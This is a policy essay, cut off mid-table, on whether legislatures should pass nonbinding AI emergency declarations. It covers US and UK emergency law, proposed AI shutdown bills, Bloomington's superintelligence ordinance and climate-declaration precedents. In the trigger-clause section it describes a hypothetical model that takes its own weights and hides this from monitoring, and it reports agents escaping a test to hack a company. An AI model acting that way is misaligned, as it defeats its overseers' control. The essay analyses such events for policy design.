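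Trump's position is a bigger obstacle. In September he called warnings about AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* adds that he dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and resisted calls for tighter oversight. Republican voters have therefore already heard from their party's leader, who probably influences them more than Bannon can. A Republican sponsor would not cancel that influence, but would give Republicans who disagree with Trump about AI a way to say so without siding with Sanders.

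### Sponsors and the size of the vote

A declaration backed only by Democrats could pass the House, where a united majority can adopt a resolution without the minority. It would have much more trouble in the Senate, where ending debate on a contested resolution normally takes 60 votes, which lets 41 senators prevent a final vote.

If the House adopted a declaration by 225 votes to 210, with every Republican against, Democrats would gain an official position of the House, which carries more weight than a letter or list of signatures. They could also move quickly and keep strong wording, since they wouldn't have to bargain with Republicans over the text. Their members would be on the record, so a Democrat who later wavered on an AI bill would have to explain why.

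The 210 Republicans would also be on the record. A public vote makes changing sides awkward for opponents as well as supporters. During a fast takeoff, the sponsors might need dozens of them to support emergency powers within weeks, and each would first have to explain why they had voted that there was no emergency. Many might have voted no because of the sponsor, the timing or a phrase about oligarchs, but the record wouldn't show that. By then, voters would also have learned which side each party was on.

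If 30 Democrats and 30 Republicans instead signed a joint statement with the same central claim, it would not be the House's position and would probably get less coverage. But it would leave the other 375 members uncommitted, and the next Republican to become worried about AI would have 30 Republican colleagues to join. Undecided Republican voters would also find the statement harder to dismiss as a Democratic project.

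The smaller bipartisan text looks better for anyone who wants to pass legislation. While Trump is president, a bill he opposes needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and Democrats don't have those votes alone. A party-line vote therefore uses up goodwill among the members its sponsors will need later. A party-line vote makes more sense for a party whose main aim, also a legitimate one, is to show voters how it differs from its opponents before 2028.

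Bipartisanship has drawbacks too. Sanders attracts attention that a pair of little-known sponsors would not, and Republicans may ask for so many changes that the text ends up saying only that AI is important. Waiting for them could also take longer than a fast takeoff allows. Sponsors can limit these problems by settling the central claim before recruiting and by setting a deadline. The UK statement is a useful model because it made a specific claim about national security and still attracted a few Conservative MPs.

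Sanders could help most by supporting a declaration without leading it. Ideally, one Democrat and one Republican would draft the text together and be its lead sponsors, since a Republican who joined after the announcement would seem to be signing on to someone else's project. The sponsors should also set a minimum number of votes from the smaller side, not only a total. The Senate's 60-vote rule already has a similar effect. House leaders would have to impose a minimum on themselves, for example by refusing to schedule a vote until 30 Republicans had co-sponsored the text. The exact number is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance would make it harder for activists to push leaders into a party-line vote. If only a dozen Republicans had signed on by the deadline, the sponsors would probably do better to publish the list of co-sponsors than to force a vote that put nearly all the other Republicans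 on record against the declaration.

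## What powers a declaration can prepare, and what it cannot

A nonbinding declaration would not change the government's legal powers, even if 80 senators voted for it. The president can already declare an emergency without asking Congress, so the vote would not "pre-authorise" a quicker response to a fast takeoff, as supporters might hope. But the president lacks a statute with emergency powers suited to AI.

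### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency continuously since 1933. The act lets the president declare an emergency and doesn't define the term, so the president has a lot of discretion. To declare one, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

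The proclamation activates no powers by itself. The president must also name each provision of other statutes under which the government will act. More than a hundred such provisions are available in a national emergency, on subjects such as military construction and calling up reservists. Congress wrote most of them decades ago, and apparently none deals specifically with advanced AI.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president tells Congress, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. Presidents often renew emergencies, so dozens are still in force.

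Congress can end an emergency early, but only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of the required two-thirds.

Congress can also declare a national emergency itself by passing a law, and a few statutes give the executive extra powers when it does. For example, the military can call up whole units of reservists "in time of war or of national emergency declared by Congress". A joint resolution that called AI a "national emergency" might activate powers that have nothing to do with AI. Sponsors of a joint resolution should avoid the phrase or state in the text that the resolution does not declare a national emergency for the purposes of any other law.

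### Existing powers that might reach AI companies

Presidents have most often combined the National Emergencies Act with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A president could use the 1977 law to stop a Chinese AI laboratory from renting American computing power. It would be much less useful against an American company training a model in Texas. The president could cite the company's foreign investors or imported chips, but that would stretch a law about foreign transactions to cover domestic research.

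The 1977 act also has an exception for "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. An AI developer could argue that the exception also covers a model's outputs, and perhaps even its weights, the numbers set during training.

The Supreme Court has recently read emergency statutes narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it ruled 6–3 that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 act did not include imposing tariffs. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it ruled that an official's power to "waive or modify" student loan rules during a national emergency did not include cancelling about $430 billion of debt. In both cases the Court decided what the statute authorised, not whether there was an emergency, so a congressional vote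 confirming the emergency would not have helped either president.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies more easily to domestic companies, and its main powers don't depend on a declared emergency. The president can require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government can also demand information from industry. Joe Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report on the largest models they were training. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

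A president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve computing power for safety testing, or to find out what a laboratory was building. But Congress designed the act to get companies to produce things, so a president who used it to stop a company from training a model would face a serious legal challenge. Most of the act also expires unless Congress extends it, which Congress has done many times, so those parts may no longer be in force.

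None of these laws clearly allows the president to order an American company to stop developing a dangerous model.

### What a resolution is worth in court

*INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes, also explains why Congress can't create the missing power by resolution. The House had overturned an immigration judge's decision to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The Supreme Court ruled that when Congress acts with the "purpose and effect" of altering the legal rights of people outside the legislature, both chambers must agree and the president must have a chance to veto.

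The original National Emergencies Act let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution. The ruling led Congress to replace this with a joint resolution in 1985.

*Chadha* probably also rules out passing a law now that would let officials shut down AI systems once both chambers adopted a concurrent resolution declaring an AI emergency. The later resolution would have real consequences and avoid a veto, but it would alter the rights of AI companies without going to the president, which the Court said Congress couldn't do. A safer law would make the power depend on a fact that an official has to establish, or on a joint resolution.

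There is still a narrow way in which a nonbinding vote might matter. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president and not on a particular statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which courts now use as the standard test, made the president's power depend partly on what Congress wanted:

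| Position of Congress | President's power | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Has authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | The government shuts down a model under a statute passed for that purpose |
| Has neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | The president orders a pause in training when no statute covers the subject |
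| Opposes it, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | The president orders a pause after Congress has passed a law against one |

Suppose a president ordered a pause without a statute authorising it, and an AI company sued. If Congress had passed a concurrent resolution calling AI an emergency and urging the executive to act, the government's lawyers could cite it as some evidence that the president was not defying Congress. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), no statute directly authorised the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, but the Supreme Court upheld it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

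But that case concerned foreign affairs, and presidents had been settling such claims for well over a century. They have no comparable history of closing domestic technology companies. A resolution that only declared AI dangerous wouldn't show that Congress approved of any particular response, and a resolution of one chamber wouldn't show what Congress as a whole wanted. If the resolution called for legislation, the company could argue that Congress thought a new law was necessary.

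If the Senate voted down an AI emergency resolution, a company's lawyers could cite that vote against a president who later tried to act alone. In *Youngstown*, several justices pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered giving the government power to seize plants and had decided against it. The argument from a failed resolution would be similar but weaker.

### Emergency powers in the United Kingdom

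British ministers already have general emergency powers, which they can use without a symbolic vote. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency includes an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, such as loss of life or disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food or energy. Ministers can use the powers only if the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and new rules are urgently needed.

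The monarch then makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscate property, so ministers could probably use them to switch off a data centre. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

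A Commons motion calling AI an emergency would therefore add nothing to these powers, though it might make ministers more willing to use them. Ministers would still have to show that the legal conditions applied, which could be difficult if AI capability was rising quickly but had not yet disrupted anything. British governments have been reluctant to use Part 2. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, they relied on other laws instead. This may be one reason Alex Sobel and his co-sponsors wanted a specific power to order AI shutdowns.

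### Two bills that would create new powers

Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would do what a declaration can't. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the secretary of homeland security a standby power to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary could use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

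The bill would also require the secretary to issue rules, within 90 days of enactment, making the largest AI companies maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. A legal power to order a shutdown is of little use if the company has no reliable way to carry one out. In writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or switching to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

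Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Most of its restrictions would apply without an incident. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a sign that a model may pose systemic risks. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

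After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

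| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | None for the ban and the pause, which would apply once the bill became law |
| Systems affected | Those whose computing power for development would cost more than $100 million | Superintelligence, and for the pause, systems trained with at least 10^25 operations |
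| Main power | Order a company to restrict or shut down a system | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, then approve or refuse new systems |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations; companies could lose assets and permission to operate |
| Last reported status | In the House, "under deliberation" | In committee; Sanders plans to bring it back in January |

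The AI Kill Switch Act (status from Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) and Sanders's bill will both lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the threat of a veto will remain under the new Democratic majorities. Some people who share Sanders's concern think the ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

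The ban's sponsors changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some existing models arguably met that definition. The version announced on 23 September instead covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity. The difference between "match" and "exceed" would hardly matter in a declaration, but it could determine whether someone had committed a crime under a law with 20-year prison sentences.

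The condition for ending the pause needs similar care. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted to help them could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. Sanders had proposed an even vaguer condition in March, in a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). People could argue for years about whether a given law met that description.

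### A trigger clause, step by step

The emergency section of the AI Kill Switch Act is a trigger clause, meaning it specifies a condition and what happens when that condition is met. Suppose Congress had enacted the bill as introduced. A company that earned $3 billion from its AI last year sells online access to a model that took $400 million of computing power to train. Its engineers discover that the model gained access to its own weights without permission while doing a job for a customer, and hid this from the company's monitoring system.

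1. **Coverage.** The model passes the $100 million threshold. The company operates it, offers it to outside customers and earned more than the required $500 million from the technology in the previous year.
2. **Condition.** Unauthorised access to its own weights is one of the bill's examples of a "loss-of-control scenario", and hiding an action from a monitoring system also counts as a covered incident. Nobody has to have died or lost money. If the model had instead caused accidental harm with no sign of lost control, the threshold would be ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
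3. **Report.** The company has 15 days to tell the secretary. In this case it does so on Tuesday.
4. **Order.** The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and, on Wednesday, orders the company to stop running the model. The order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.
5. **Compliance.** As soon as practicable, the company must stop the model, preserve its weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has done so. Officials then check, on site if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.
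6. **Appeal.** The company has until Friday to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.
7. **Penalty.** If the company ignores the order for ten days, it could owe up to $200 million, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

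An earlier nonbinding declaration would not change any of these steps. At most, it might give the secretary more political confidence on Wednesday.

The example also works only because the company had released the model. To be covered, a company must make "such technology" available to others. If the company had used the model only for its own research, its lawyers could argue that the secretary had no power over it. In a fast takeoff, the most dangerous system might well be one that no customer had used. The secretary could try to close this gap when updating the bill's definitions, but Congress could close it more securely in the bill itself.

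Excluding incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" leaves another gap. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped and hacked another company in July. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, even though the victim was real. Sponsors could prevent that argument by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

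The 15-day reporting period is also long for a fast takeoff, and it starts only when the company learns of the incident. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. If a company took that long to discover an incident and then used the full 15 days to report it, the government would not find out for about a month.

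A nonbinding declaration can have a trigger clause too, but the clause can bind only the chamber that adopts it. The Senate could, for instance, agree to take up a specified emergency bill within two days and limit debate if the secretary of homeland security reported a loss-of-control incident. This would make the declaration practically useful by removing some procedural delay. A later Senate could change the rule, and the bill would still need the House and the president.

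### Whether standby powers are too dangerous

Critics of standby powers worry that officials will use them for purposes Congress never intended. Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that the framers suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". In 2019, for example, Trump declared a border emergency after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall, then used it to redirect military construction funds.

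AI companies have reason to take this seriously. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law Congress passed to secure supplies for the Korean War, against Anthropic because the company had refused to lift some of its limits on military use of its models.

The AI Kill Switch Act could be open to similar abuse because it defines losing control broadly. The definition covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. A secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticising the president could probably find such a malfunction at any large developer. The secretary's order would take effect immediately, and customers might leave before a court ruled on it.

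The bill does offer some protection by requiring the secretary to identify an incident, keep the response proportionate, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. But it sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't require Congress to approve it. Information that companies give the secretary under the bill would also be exempt from freedom of information laws. This would protect trade secrets and security details but make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

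Drawing on the British act, Congress could strengthen these safeguards by making each shutdown order expire after 30 days unless both chambers voted to extend it by joint resolution. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced in 2019, would similarly have ended all national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. A deadline could end a necessary order too soon if Congress was deadlocked, so the secretary should be able to issue a new order on evidence of a new or continuing danger, subject to quick court review.

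Standby powers can also fail because nobody uses them. The president can fire the secretary of homeland security, who would probably not shut down a leading American model while the president was calling AI warnings a hoax. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the secretary to publish a decision, with reasons, within 48 hours of receiving a report of a serious incident. The secretary could still decide not to act, but would have to do so publicly.

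A nonbinding declaration is much safer in this respect because it creates no power to abuse. A president might still cite it to justify an aggressive use of an existing law, such as taking control of an AI company's computing power. Sponsors could guard against this by stating that the declaration doesn't authorise or endorse any executive action. That statement would remove the little help the declaration might otherwise give a president under Jackson's test, but the trade-off seems reasonable.

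## Telling follow-through from performance

Bloomington's city council has gone further with AI resolutions than almost any other elected body. In June 2026, it passed a nonbinding resolution on AI. In November, it passed a ban on superintelligence, but the mayor vetoed it.

Council member Dave Rollo, who wrote both texts, had made an earlier attempt in 2023. Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023) summarises that resolution in nearly the same words the council used for the 2026 one. Rollo withdrew it after an hour of deliberation, according to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. Three years later, the council passed almost the same requests 9–0. Something other than a declaration had changed the council's mind, most likely the progress of AI.

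As adopted, Bloomington City Council's June resolution required only that the city clerk send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president. The rest was requests, mostly to other governments. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) later reported that the council had directed city officials to analyse existential risks, but the council had urged federal representatives to do that. This small error credited the city with assigning work that it had only asked others to do.

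On the same day that the council voted 9–0 for a request to Congress about existential risk, it split 5–4 over closing part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars each year. The street closure affects local businesses and the city's budget, while the request requires almost no sacrifice from council members. The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it looks.

### The ban and the veto

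On 4 November, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to ban distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that the ban wasn't currently enforceable, because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence and when it will arrive. He also conceded that a fine of $2,500 a day wouldn't matter to OpenAI. He rejected the charge of "political theater" and hoped that hundreds of other cities would follow. He thought local laws might help people seek court orders against AI companies.

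Reports conflict about the final text. RedState (2026), a conservative opinion site, described fines of up to $2,500 a day. It said repeal would require scientists to agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology was safe, and then more than 95% of registered voters to vote for repeal. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had removed the 95% requirement and possible fines for users.

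The conflict over fines is probably a misunderstanding. The council seems to have dropped fines for users but kept penalties for companies, which would fit WBIW's report that the city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor. Indiana Public Media is more likely to be right about the repeal vote. It described a specific amendment, and Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, also reported that the council had amended the ordinance before passing it. RedState's article doesn't mention any amendments.

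RedState noticed that Rollo, in his memo on the ordinance's cost, told his colleagues that it created no financial liability because the city would have complete discretion over enforcement. A law that the city never has to enforce is not very different from a declaration.

Mayor Kerry Thomson announced her veto on 19 November. She acknowledged that AI carried risks, but told Indiana Public Media that the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity. Askins reports that she also worried about discouraging researchers and investors. Rollo had tried to address that worry at a council meeting the night before, saying the ban didn't cover the AI that local businesses and Indiana University were using.

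The council's first chance to override the veto came on 2 December, the day of Sanders's speech in the Senate. An override needed six of nine votes. The measure had won seven in November, but members who vote for an ordinance don't always vote to override the mayor. In July, the council fell two votes short of overriding her veto of the Kirkwood Avenue closure (Indiana Public Media, *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure*, 2026). There appears to be no published report that the council overrode the AI veto. Rollo had said he hoped to work with Thomson on a version she would sign.

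Rollo's plan to influence Congress through hundreds of cities has a precedent. In the 1980s, well over a hundred British councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones, but the national government kept its nuclear weapons. The councils had more effect when they withheld cooperation the government needed. In 1982, ministers called off Hard Rock, a national civil defence exercise, after many councils refused to take part.

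Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, similarly called Bloomington's ban "pointless" and suggested that the city work on things it could realistically control, such as rules for police cameras and for buying digital technology.

### The same council and the licence plate cameras

Bloomington had done some of that. On 4 March 2026, the council unanimously passed a resolution on the city's Flock cameras, which read licence plates automatically. Residents had protested in January because they feared federal agents would use the cameras for immigration enforcement. Up to 50 people came to the March meeting, according to Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington City Council passes Flock limits resolution, delays considering housing ordinance* (2026).

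The council required a report on the city's contracts with Flock and asked the mayor to immediately stop any expansion of the programme. It also said it intended to write an ordinance. Members of the public who spoke at the meeting called the resolution a good "first step", as B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington city council adopts resolution on Flock license-plate reader cameras* reported.

In April, Thomson announced that the city hadn't renewed its contract. On 14 October, the council unanimously banned the licence plate readers, as well as surveillance cameras whose footage outsiders could obtain. By then, the city had removed the 11 cameras covered by the lapsed contract, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). Contracts for eight other cameras or mobile systems were still active.

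The camera resolution concerned equipment that the city paid for and could remove, and the council addressed it to a mayor who could act within weeks. The AI resolution concerned companies in other states, and the council addressed it mainly to federal officials who had no obligation to reply. These differences probably explain more than any difference in the council's sincerity.

But the council's resolution on the cameras may not have caused what followed. Thomson had said around the time of the January protest that cancelling the contract was "an option". In July, the Monroe County commissioners, who were not subject to the resolution, voted to cancel their own Flock contract. The protests may have led to all these decisions.

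### First step or substitute

A symbolic act can make real action more likely by committing people to a cause. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About one in six agreed when this was the first request, compared with about three-quarters of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Rollo could reasonably hope that the June resolution had the same effect on his colleagues.

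A symbolic act can also satisfy the demand for action. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman argued that governments often calm the public with gestures while organised interests keep the material benefits. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) explains why legislators might be content with this. Voters often reward them for taking a popular position, even if nothing comes of it.

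Whether other people see the gesture may affect which of these happens. In one experiment in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza gave some passers-by a poppy to wear for Remembrance Day and others a poppy in an envelope, then had someone ask them for a donation. Those with the envelope gave more than those wearing the poppy. The researchers argued that people who show support in public have already made a good impression, so they feel less need to do more. Legislators' votes are usually public, so they could be more like the worn poppy. But voters and campaigners can remind legislators of how they voted, and nobody in the experiment gave participants a similar reminder.

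David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the risk of substitution more directly in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They compared people's support for a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered with their support when a much milder "nudge" was also available, which would put households on a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Participants could support both policies, so choosing the nudge didn't require giving up the tax.

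Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. The researchers proposed that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax but stayed just as popular.

A nonbinding AI declaration differs from a green electricity plan because it has no direct effect on the problem. People who understood this would have little reason to think a law was no longer needed. But the word "emergency" could mislead people who know it from hurricanes and pandemics, when officials who declare emergencies often do get extra powers. Someone who heard that the Senate had declared an AI emergency might assume that the government was now in charge of the problem. The experiments suggest that sponsors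 could easily guard against this by saying clearly and often that the vote changes nothing by itself.

Other research suggests that substitution is far from inevitable. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber studied whether thinking about personal green behaviour makes people less supportive of climate policy, and summarised their answer in the title of their 2021 paper, *Moderating spillover: Focusing on personal sustainable behavior rarely hinders and can boost climate policy support*. Both papers measured what people said they supported, not how legislators voted months later.

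### What followed the climate declarations

Climate emergency declarations provide the largest body of evidence on what governments do after declaring an emergency that gives them no new powers. Bristol's council declared a climate emergency in November 2018, and most other British councils followed within a few years. The American campaign for a president to declare a climate emergency is a different case, because campaigners wanted the declaration for the statutory powers it would bring.

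In January 2022, the campaign group Climate Emergency UK found that about four in five UK councils had published a climate action plan. When it scored what councils had done in 2023, the average was about 32%. Both figures include councils that never declared an emergency, so we can't tell from them what the declarations added. Councils that declared early were also probably keener to act already. The number of declaring councils that set aside new money would be a better test than the number of plans, but there seems to be no comparable count of it. Councils' limited budgets and powers also explain part of the gap between plans and action.

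The UK Parliament's declaration looks like a much clearer success. On 1 May 2019, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. Eight weeks later, a legally binding target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 replaced the country's target of an 80% cut.

But the government had started the process months before the motion, in October 2018, when it asked its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, when the country should reach net zero. The committee published its advice on 2 May 2019, the day after the motion, so it must have finished nearly all the work before MPs debated the emergency. Ministers could then act quickly because the Climate Change Act 2008 already let them change the target by order, with Parliament's approval, instead of passing a new Act.

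The motion might still have made it harder for ministers to ignore the advice, but that effect is hard to separate from those of the school strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests in central London in April. For AI, the more useful lesson may be that Parliament acted within weeks because the law and the expert advice were ready.

### How companies might respond

AI companies could respond to a declaration by promising to regulate themselves, and some have already made that promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody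 can enforce it in court.

A company could keep these promises with little effort, and truthfully say that it had an auditor and a committee, by renaming an existing safety committee, hiring an auditor to answer a few narrow questions, and publishing a short summary of the results. Another company could make the same claim after letting its auditor publish criticism and test its most capable models before employees started using them, and giving its board committee the power to delay a release.

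The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House give some idea of what to expect. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

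A low score may mean that a company kept quiet about its work, especially on security, where publishing details can help attackers. But a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to a legislature deciding whether to pass a law. The range of scores also suggests that legislators should judge each company separately, because a company that does little can benefit from the reputation of one that does more.

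The most convincing response is one that puts a company's business at risk. If Anthropic actually halts development of its most advanced models, as Amodei announced before Sanders's speech, it will risk losing customers and market position, whereas a new policy document carries no such risk. The halt would be less convincing if Anthropic resumed within a few weeks without explaining what had changed.

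The accord could also act like the green electricity plan in the carbon tax experiments. House Speaker Mike Johnson already thought that companies should police AI safety themselves, and legislators who agree with him can now point to a signed agreement. There is no direct evidence that any AI bill has lost votes because of the accord, and Congress was passing little on AI before the companies signed it. Still, supporters of a declaration should expect companies to cite the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary, and have a list ready of what the signatories have and haven't done.

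### What to check after six and twelve months

A declaration is much easier to judge if its sponsors say in advance what they expect it to lead to. The checks below would work for Congress, a state legislature or a city council.

| Check | After 6 months | After 12 months | What should not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named official | One person is responsible for the follow-up and has published a plan | That person has reported in public on what happened | A working group that nobody in particular leads |
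| Money | The legislature has approved funds or assigned staff | Staff have produced something specific, such as a shutdown exercise | An existing programme under a new name |
| Deadlines | A committee has set a date for a hearing or vote on a particular bill | The committee has kept to the date or explained the delay | A promise to act "as soon as possible" |
| Changed decisions | Officials have reconsidered a contract, permit, purchase or bill | At least one has turned out differently, and records show why | Speeches and press releases that mention the declaration |

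The best evidence of follow-through is a changed decision, because a government can appoint an AI coordinator with a budget and a timetable and still decide everything as it would have before. Trump nominally passed the first check within a week of signing the accord, when he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment will be stronger evidence if Clayton can show that a company changed its plans because of something his staff found.

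The Bloomington AI resolution did poorly on these checks. In December 2026, six months after the vote, no official had a continuing duty under it, and the council had attached no money or deadlines. The council did pass the ordinance, which would have counted as a changed decision if Thomson had signed it. The camera resolution did much better, because the city let a contract lapse within two months and the council passed a ban within eight.

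A good result after a declaration doesn't show that the declaration caused it. Before the vote, sponsors should list the bills, budgets and appointments already on the way. In April 2019, such a list for the UK would have included the Climate Change Committee's advice on net zero, and fewer people would later have credited the new target to the motion. Sponsors can also choose a similar legislature that has not voted as a comparison, and Monroe County's decision on cameras provides one for Bloomington. If both places act at about the same time, the vote probably mattered less than it seems.

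The sponsors shouldn't do the scoring, because they have an interest in finding success. A legislature's auditor or research office would be a better choice, and a local newspaper could do it for a city council. Climate Emergency UK trained volunteers to score councils, an inexpensive way to judge many places at once, and let each council respond before it published the results. The scorers should look for records such as contracts, budgets and minutes rather than rely on officials' accounts of how seriously they took the vote.

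Six months could be too long to wait in a fast takeoff. If a declaration's sponsors call it urgent, it would be reasonable to check after 30 days whether anyone is responsible for the follow-up and whether a committee has set a date for a bill. Neither step needs much money, and a legislature that has done neither within a month is probably not treating the subject as an emergency.

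## How one declaration changes belief in the next

Opponents of a declaration fear that if two quiet years followed it, people would be less likely to believe a second one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to estimate how much credibility the second one might lose.

Applied to a declaration, the rule gives:

credibility = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

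In the formula, p is the probability the audience gave to an emergency beforehand, h is the chance that the legislature declares an emergency when there is one, and f is the chance that it declares one when there isn't.

If p = 0.10, h = 0.90 and f = 0.05, then 100 of every 1,000 periods of equal length would have an emergency, and the legislature would declare an emergency in 90 of those. It would also declare one in 45 of the other 900. Of the 135 declarations, 90 would be true, so credibility is 67%. A third of the declarations would be false even though the legislature rarely makes a mistake, because emergencies are rare too.

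### What a false alarm costs

The audience has to learn f from experience. Suppose it starts from a Beta(1,19) belief, a spread of possible values for f that averages 1 in 20. This is roughly the belief of someone who has watched 20 periods without an emergency and heard a false alarm in one of them. Each new false alarm adds one to both numbers, so the average rises to 2 in 21, then 3 in 22.

| False alarms | Audience's estimate of f | Credibility of the next declaration |
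|---|---|---|
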